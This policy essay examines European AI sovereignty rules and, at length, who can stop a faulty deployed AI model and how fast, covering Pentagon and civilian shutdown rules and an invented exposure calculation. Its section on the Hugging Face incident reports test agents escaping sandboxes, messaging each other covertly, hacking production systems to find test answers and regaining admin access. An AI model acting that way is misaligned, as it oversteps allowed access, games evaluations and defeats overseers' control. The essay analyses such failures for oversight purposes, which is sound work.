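Nobody yet knows how much more a government would pay for a European service of the same quality, and the proposal doesn't define how large a premium would be "disproportionate". In tenders for innovative cloud and AI products, buyers would also have to give credit for European technology. Mondaq reported that the credit would be worth at most 15 of 120 points, which could decide a close contest but could not make up for a much worse or more expensive product.

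Hardware is the largest gap in the plan. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The Commission left hardware out of the tests for all four levels. It had little choice, because excluding American chips would exclude nearly every provider that can run a large model, including Mistral, which relies on Nvidia's processors. A service could pass level 4 and still be unable to expand if Washington stopped chip sales.

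Buyers may also have to accept a weaker model. Mistral's models have generally scored below the best American ones on public tests. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, seemed to accept this in September, when she said Europe could gain the most value from frontier technology without developing it. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Siemens chairman who advises the Commission on industrial AI, wants Europe to put less effort into its own frontier models and more into using AI in industry.

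This approach makes sense for factories, which mostly need reliable tools. It is riskier for cyber defense, where a lag of several months matters more. It would also leave Europe dependent on foreign developers for the newest models, which are the ones Lutnick withdrew.

Some European companies do not want to buy local. Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe said businesses "cannot simply switch servers", because they would have to rewrite code across their supply chains. He represents American companies, but European firms that built their products on those companies' platforms face the same work. Other firms are moving anyway, and the research company Gartner found that a fifth of European workloads were shifting to local clouds.

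Some supporters of digital sovereignty think the proposal would change too little. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion concluded in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it would probably preserve the status quo. The Commission's figures give this some support, since it expects 70% of government work to stay at a level that American companies can reach. The Commission also did not restrict who may build the new data centers it wants, and the European Pirate Party warned that this could strengthen the big American companies.

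### Can only Washington limit its own powers?

Chavez argues that Europe is spending money on the wrong remedy. Washington has power even over European-owned services if they use American chips and software, so he says only Washington, and no provider, can credibly promise that a service will stay on. He wants the limits he proposed for American export deals to become law eventually. If American services still couldn't qualify under binding limits, he thinks, the EU's sovereignty levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty.

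Washington has accepted limits of this kind before. After the New York Times revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European bank-transfer data, allied governments obtained European oversight of the Treasury's requests. A 2022 presidential order limited American surveillance of foreigners and created a court to hear their complaints.

European governments can reply that a president can cancel an order like that in a day. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez agrees, so he wants Congress to act. But Congress could repeal a law too, and a law would probably let the president make exceptions in an emergency and decide what counts as one. Washington did not consult its allies before the June order, so a government that fears another like it has good reason not to wait for Congress.

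The main advantage of ownership rules is that they don't need American consent. They also improve Europe's bargaining position, because a government with a usable alternative can ask for better terms. Europe can adopt such rules while negotiating with Washington for access, and some European leaders seem to want both. After the June order, leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for trusted allies, and EU officials later made a similar request.

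### Who can stop a sovereign model?

The Commission wants to ensure that no foreign state can switch off a European government's AI, but the government itself may not be able to switch it off either. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers can shut them down. If it buys a hosted service from S3NS or another European provider, it can stop sending requests, but the provider controls the running model. Other agencies may use the same model, and they would keep using it unless the provider stopped it for everyone.

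The Commission's criteria for level 2 contain detailed rules against foreign interference, but they don't require the provider to give a buyer its own means of stopping a model, or to show that those means work. The higher levels mainly add tests of ownership, citizenship and control over software. A provider could meet them without having agreed on a procedure for when a ministry finds at night that its model is giving dangerous answers.

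Blocking remote features also has a drawback. A developer that can withdraw a faulty model remotely can also disrupt the service, so a provider would have to disable that ability. An American developer that found a serious fault could then only warn the European host, much as Anthropic could only warn the Pentagon about a copy of Claude Gov. A buyer could deal with much of this problem in its contract by naming who may order a stop and how soon the provider must carry it out.

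## Can a government's own power to stop a system replace the supplier's?

A government can specify in its contract who may stop a hosted model. Some US rules already require officials to keep the ability to stop a system themselves. If those rules work, shutting the supplier out of a running system reduces safety only a little, because someone in the government can still halt it when it goes wrong.

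### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both weapons that can select and attack targets on their own and weapons whose operators choose the targets. Each system must show its operators what state it is in and give them "clear procedures" for switching its functions on and off. It must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. A drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley for an hour shouldn't follow them into the next valley.

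A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms change substantially, so replacing its AI model could restart the process. The Pentagon doesn't require these reviews for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive them for "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

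Most military uses of language models probably fall outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. In Maven, Claude helped analysts find possible targets and write reports about them before any weapon was involved. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The meaning of "autonomous weapon" is also disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions.

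Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires the Pentagon to review it every year. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could significantly change policy on autonomous warfare.

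Congress may settle some of this. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would require autonomous weapons to have methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes that return control to a person. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's Republican majority accepted text drawn largely from a Democratic bill. The House committee's version left more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain.

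### The "governable" principle

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive applies them to AI in weapons. Under the last principle, AI should be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principles cover the department's AI generally, including office chatbots as well as missiles. NATO adopted a very similar principle in 2021, which also includes deactivation.

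The principle sets designers the goal of building in an off switch, but does not specify who must use it or how bad the behavior must be before they do.

Trump's June memorandum requires national security AI to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean turning the system off or just rewriting a prompt, so the wording is looser than the 2020 principle, although nothing in the memorandum cancels that principle.

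### The rule that agencies must discontinue some AI

Civilian agencies have a more direct duty. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following minimum practices for such AI, including testing before deployment, assessing the likely effects, and "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" (quoted by the consulting firm ML Strategies, 2025). Agencies must also provide safeguards that let people intervene, according to the National Law Review.

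If a high-impact use doesn't follow these practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies also need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, and must give it up if they can't reduce the risk enough. Trump's June memorandum refers to this rule as a standard for other agencies to match, which suggests the White House still considered the rule current.

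The rule requires an agency to end its own use of a model, which does not stop the model for other users. If the Department of Veterans Affairs found a fault in a hosted model and stopped sending it requests, the Social Security Administration could keep using it, perhaps without hearing about the fault.

The exemptions are broad. Small, short pilot programs don't have to follow the minimum practices, though an agency should apply them where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must renew each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Most importantly for the military, the rule excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices.

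Until June, national security agencies had separate guidance under a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. Trump rescinded both immediately and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy that resembles the civilian rules as far as appropriate. If the replacement includes the duty to discontinue, that duty would cover systems like Maven for the first time under Trump. Trump's memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

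### What a working stop needs

Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a model to decide which patients a nurse should call first, and a new version starts ranking chest pain too low. Someone has to notice the pattern, even though each ranking may look reasonable on its own. A designated person on duty must have the authority to stop the model without waiting for a committee, and a switch that staff have already tested. The nurses then need another way to decide whom to call first, such as the previous version or a paper list. The department must also know which other hospitals run the same version, including any that bought it as part of another company's product.

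A government without all five has a weak stop capability, meaning the practical ability to halt a deployed model and every running copy of it. Existing rules supply some of them:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Governable principle | Civilian rule on high-impact AI | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Feedback to operators, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring data for operators, and a record of incidents |
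| Person with authority | Trained operators | Nobody named | Officials who accept the risk, overseen by a chief AI officer | Operators and commanders |
| Mechanism | Procedures for deactivating functions | Ability to deactivate | A plan to discontinue use | Methods for intervention or termination |
| Fallback | End the attack or ask an operator | None stated | Safeguards for human intervention | Manual control |
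| List of running copies | None in its general policy | None stated | Yearly list of uses | None reported |

The directive's safeguards are most complete for a single weapon, because the directive requires realistic testing and gives a trained operator the controls. They are less useful when hundreds of copies share a fault, because switching off one drone doesn't stop the others. Someone higher up has to connect the reports and order the rest switched off.

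The last row is the weakest. Civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of what they use AI for, but one entry could cover a single copy of a model or a thousand. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that most of the civilian inventories it reviewed had missing or inaccurate information, even though they only had to list uses.

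A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, requires programmers to record the models and versions they use to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a model turned out to write insecure code, officials could use these records to find the affected programs, but not to find where the model itself was still running.

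Most of the Air Force programs that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed could not show how they had defined the technical data they needed for their equipment. A program that neglects this question for an aircraft may also fail to request the records it would need to diagnose an AI model. Neither audit tested whether officials could halt a running AI system, so both are indirect evidence of a government's ability to do so.

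### Why operators should hold the switch

Operators can see what depends on a system. The directive allows a ship to use supervised weapons that automatically fire at incoming missiles. If one of these weapons starts misidentifying targets, the crew knows whether missiles are still coming and whether another gun can take over. A developer on another continent wouldn't know either of these things, and shutting the weapon down during an attack could let a missile sink the ship.

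Commanders are also legally responsible in a way that a developer's engineers are not. Under the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026, commanders still answer for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use, according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A commander can order a unit to stop using a system and punish anyone who disobeys. If a company could override that order, or stop the system without one, it would be harder to say who was responsible for the result.

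The case for relying on operators to stop a system is convincing when a fault is visible and the danger is local, but weaker when the operator can't see the fault or doesn't want to stop.

### What operators may not know

A developer can compare reports from thousands of customers and examine how it trained the model, but a military unit sees only its own results. If a model gives slightly wrong distances in one kind of terrain, the unit may blame its maps or its sensors. The budget office allows for this problem in civilian agencies by letting those without access to a model's code, weights or data test it by sending it questions, or by giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back. In the second case, the agency depends on the supplier to find out whether it should stop using the product.

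The new targeting doctrine makes detection more important because it describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The monitor's power to intervene would then be the main protection against a mistake, but people who watch a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. The doctrine itself warns against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't choose or strike targets by itself. If so, the doctrine describes future systems, which is a good reason to design their controls now.

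### Pressure to keep going

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that defend against drones, telling commanders to treat delay as a risk alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and every approval step gets a responsible owner and a deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Slow approval can leave soldiers exposed to drones. Under the memorandum, delivering a system also counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. But many officials who have doubts will find it easier to approve a request than to justify a rejection in writing.

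Two days later, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of drones and robots. Planners intend to have it partly working by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own authority to test equipment before use (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Under the bill, an organization that has to field drones quickly would also help decide whether they are ready.

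Civilian agencies have a milder version of this conflict. The budget office tells each chief AI officer to promote AI use and also to oversee its risks and grant waivers.

Suppliers have their own reasons to leave a system running, so giving them the power to stop it would replace the government's incentives with theirs. A developer that recalls a model loses money and admits a fault, and Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit only after newspapers had exposed it.

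### When the operator's own conduct is the problem

The governable principle applies to "unintended behavior". If an agency used a model to build profiles of Americans without legal authority, the model would be doing what its operators intended, and the people able to stop the profiling would be the ones who had started it. Anthropic wanted its surveillance restriction for cases like this, and rules about faulty systems don't replace it.

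Trump's June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying its ban on unlawful surveillance with AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The government's supporters can answer that inspectors general, congressional committees and courts already check agencies and have legal powers that no supplier has.

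Those checks work only if the people doing them learn what happened. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon under Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch has asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a review could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy, but Congress can receive the same information in private.

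### Sharing the work

A government can keep the power to stop a system for itself and still use the developer's knowledge of it. One way is to let the developer's security-cleared staff work alongside users, as OpenAI says its engineers do at the Pentagon. These staff can recognize and explain known faults, but the government can ignore their advice or send them home.

Existing duties to share fault reports are limited. The General Services Administration's AI clause makes contractors report harmful changes in a model to the government, but it doesn't cover the Pentagon's own contracts. Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, an organization that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

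The Senate committee's incident record would cover failures, unintended behavior and near misses across the US military. It would help developers only if the Pentagon passed them the relevant reports. Trump's June memorandum also told agencies to set up partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence and holding joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology, but they could also be used to pass on warnings about faults.

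Independent testers can find problems that neither the operator nor the developer wants to report. The Pentagon has an office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate committee wants it to check that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. With that little funding, the office would struggle to do its current work, and new models arriving every month would add to it.

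A joint stop procedure would go further. A supplier's right to end its contract is a clumsy way to deal with one faulty version. Under a joint procedure, the developer would warn a named officer, who would have a fixed time to stop the model, restrict it or refuse. The officer would sign an explanation for any refusal, much as Hegseth now requires from officials who turn down a counter-drone request. Because only the government could stop the model, the procedure should also satisfy Trump's ban on companies being able to disable military AI.

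This procedure would work better for faults than for misuse. If a developer's engineer suspected illegal surveillance and warned the unit responsible, that unit would be judging its own conduct. Warnings would also need to go to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general with clearance to examine the program and authority to take the case to Congress.

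## Who could stop a faulty model, and how fast?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model that a government already uses can correct the copies it hosts. For copies hosted elsewhere, it can only send a warning, and those copies keep running with the fault until other people correct or stop them.

### From discovery to the last copy

A developer will probably find a fault in its commercial service, where it can see what people ask and how the model answers. It can't see either on a classified network, so a government user would have to report a fault that appears only in military work.

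The developer then has to warn everyone who has a copy. If a contractor built the model into its own product, the developer may know only the contractor. The developer might also hesitate to report a fault for fear that the report would be used as evidence that its product was unreliable. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them. Hiding a dangerous fault would usually be much riskier than reporting it, but the ruling could discourage reports of less serious ones.

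Once the warning arrives, an official decides whether to stop the model, restrict it or keep using it. A replacement needs testing, possibly a new security approval, and delivery. Switching a model off needs none of these, so a site that can work without the model doesn't have to wait for a replacement.

Finally, someone has to confirm that every copy has stopped. Two standard federal contract clauses could help with this, but only if the model came from an excluded supplier. Under them, contractors may have to find and report where they use such a supplier's products in government work, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to.

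The orders to drop Anthropic give some idea of how long it takes to remove a model. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude the day Trump gave the order. The Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending its use of Claude, and the models were gone by the end of that week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That Monday, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

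The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude. It could surely have stopped faster if Claude had been giving dangerous answers, but a former senior defense official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, MyJoyOnline reported. Officials without a replacement they trust may also hesitate in an emergency.

### An invented example

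The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred government sites run the same faulty model, and the developer warns all of them at once. The supplier hosts the model for sixty of them and stops it in one hour. Thirty are on air-gapped networks and wait 10 days for a replacement. Ten, such as ships at sea, are disconnected and wait 45 days.

Exposure is the number of sites multiplied by the days each one keeps running the faulty model. The last two columns assume that the air-gapped and disconnected sites switch the model off themselves, after 1 day and 7 days:

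| Type of site | Sites | Days until replaced | Exposure (site-days) | Days until the site halts the model | Exposure (site-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-hosted | 60 | 1/24 | 2.5 | 1/24 | 2.5 |
| Air-gapped | 30 | 10 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
| Disconnected | 10 | 45 | 450 | 7 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | | 752.5 | | 102.5 |

If every site waits for a replacement, the ten disconnected sites account for about 60 percent of the exposure. Even if the supplier stopped its hosted service instantly, the total would barely change. Letting customers halt the model themselves cuts the exposure by 86 percent, because a site then needs only a short message and someone with authority to act on it, rather than new weights.

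The result depends heavily on how soon the warning arrives. A ship that keeps its communications off for a month can't act on a warning within a week. If the ten disconnected sites took 30 days to halt the model, the total would rise from 102.5 to 332.5 site-days.

The example also treats every site as equally important. If each hosted site handled a hundred times as many requests as each of the other sites, the hosted sites' weighted exposure would be 250. That would be a quarter of the total if the other sites waited for a replacement, and most of the total if they halted the model themselves. A site's importance also depends on how it uses the model, since a faulty model that ranks targets could do more harm in a day than one that summarizes meetings does in a year.

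The count starts when the developer sends its warning. If the fault had gone unnoticed at all 100 sites for 60 days before that, it would add 6,000 site-days of exposure, nearly eight times the total in the slower case. Finding a fault a few days sooner could therefore reduce exposure more than any improvement in how the model is stopped.

The example also assumes that officials know about every copy. If they forgot one on an air-gapped network and it ran for a year, the total in the faster case would rise from 102.5 to 466.5.

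Halting the model early lets customers avoid 650 site-days of exposure, but the model's work also goes undone for those site-days unless the sites kept an older version or can do the work another way.

### When OpenAI had to stop its own model

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could stop them without asking a customer.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

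The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and used it to leave messages for each other. Some inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, these agents broke into parts of its production systems using login credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws they found themselves.

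OpenAI published a technical report in August that included these steps:

| Date | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| June 27 | Staff traced an alert to the test agents but advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Took the compromised Artifactory service offline after an outage |
| July 7 | Restarted its cyber evaluations |
| July 19–20 | Investigated a new alert, stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test |
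| July 23 | Staff reported all work with the research model's family shut down, with the weights locked |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI let the June run continue after an alert, and 23 days passed between that alert and the block on ExploitGym. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know how significant the team's observations were. After the July 19 alert, finding the last version, which was on OpenAI's own systems, took another ten days.

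Stopping the research model also didn't undo what its agents had done. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI's staff had to rebuild a group of servers and delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. OpenAI also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June decision and the shutdown. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is still credible, because the company had little reason to invent its own failures.

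OpenAI's staff could read the agents' written reasoning and study millions of past runs to find out what had gone wrong, and they could search every place where a copy might be. A government running the same model on a closed network could have done only some of this, and only with good monitoring and a skilled staff of its own.

A government that receives only the weights may also lack the protections that OpenAI builds around its models. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own measurement on one test, but it suggests that a model that behaves well in a commercial product could behave much worse without those protections.

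### Laws and safety commitments

The EU AI Act's military and national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes, so a system built for an army comes under the act if the police start using it for ordinary law enforcement. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask them to withdraw or recall a model, and fine them if they don't comply.

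Suppose the Commission ordered the recall of a model that a defense ministry also ran on a closed network. The developer could stop selling the model and tell the ministry about the order, but it couldn't remove the ministry's copy. The ministry could argue that the exemption let it keep using the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require them to recall a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

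California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a model on a military network.

Developers' own commitments have a similar limit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below a set threshold. That promise gives a developer a reason to withhold a dangerous model from a government, but it doesn't specify what the developer should do about a copy the government already has.

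Most of what developers promise to do after releasing a model depends on running the service themselves. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI said it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. It can do this only on servers it controls.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitors send their most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules are for OpenAI's staff, so a government would have to adopt similar ones for the copies it runs.

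The D.C. Circuit's ruling might be an obstacle for a developer that wanted to promise more, because an agency could treat the ability to shut a model down remotely in an emergency as a supply-chain risk.

In October, 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that no company could keep a commitment to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that a government can do its own testing and set its own safeguards, but this requires the government to be able to find faults and stop copies by itself.

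### A stop at the wrong moment

The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A unit would also lose the model if its own officer switched it off because of a mistaken warning.

An official deciding whether to stop a model has to compare the expected harm of running it with the harm of going without it. Let *p* be the probability that the warning applies to a particular site, *F* the harm a faulty model would do there in a day, and *L* the harm of a day without any model. Stopping is better when *p* × *F* is greater than *L*. If *p* is one in five, stopping is better only if a faulty model would do more than five times as much harm per day as having no model.

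Nobody on a ship could put exact numbers on these, but comparing them shows why one rule can't suit every site. If a model sorts supply requests, a day without it does little harm, so a weak warning justifies a pause. If a crew is using it to track incoming missiles, *L* may be very high for an hour and low again afterward. The crew might reasonably finish the engagement first, or turn off only the function the warning describes.

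OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a research laboratory, where a false alarm mostly wastes time and money. A military unit in combat might instead need the model to keep running until an officer orders it to stop. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. In a war, an enemy who learned what triggered such a shutdown could try to set it off. An enemy could also forge a fault warning, so a site needs a way to check that a warning came from the developer.

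A mistaken decision to stop a model centrally can also affect many customers quickly. If the bypass behind Lutnick's June order was as minor as Anthropic said, most of the customers who lost the two models lost them for little benefit.

A tested fallback reduces the harm from both kinds of mistake. A unit that can return to an older version, or to a method its staff still practice, loses less when it stops a model that turns out to be sound. Its officers can therefore act on a warning before they are sure it is right.
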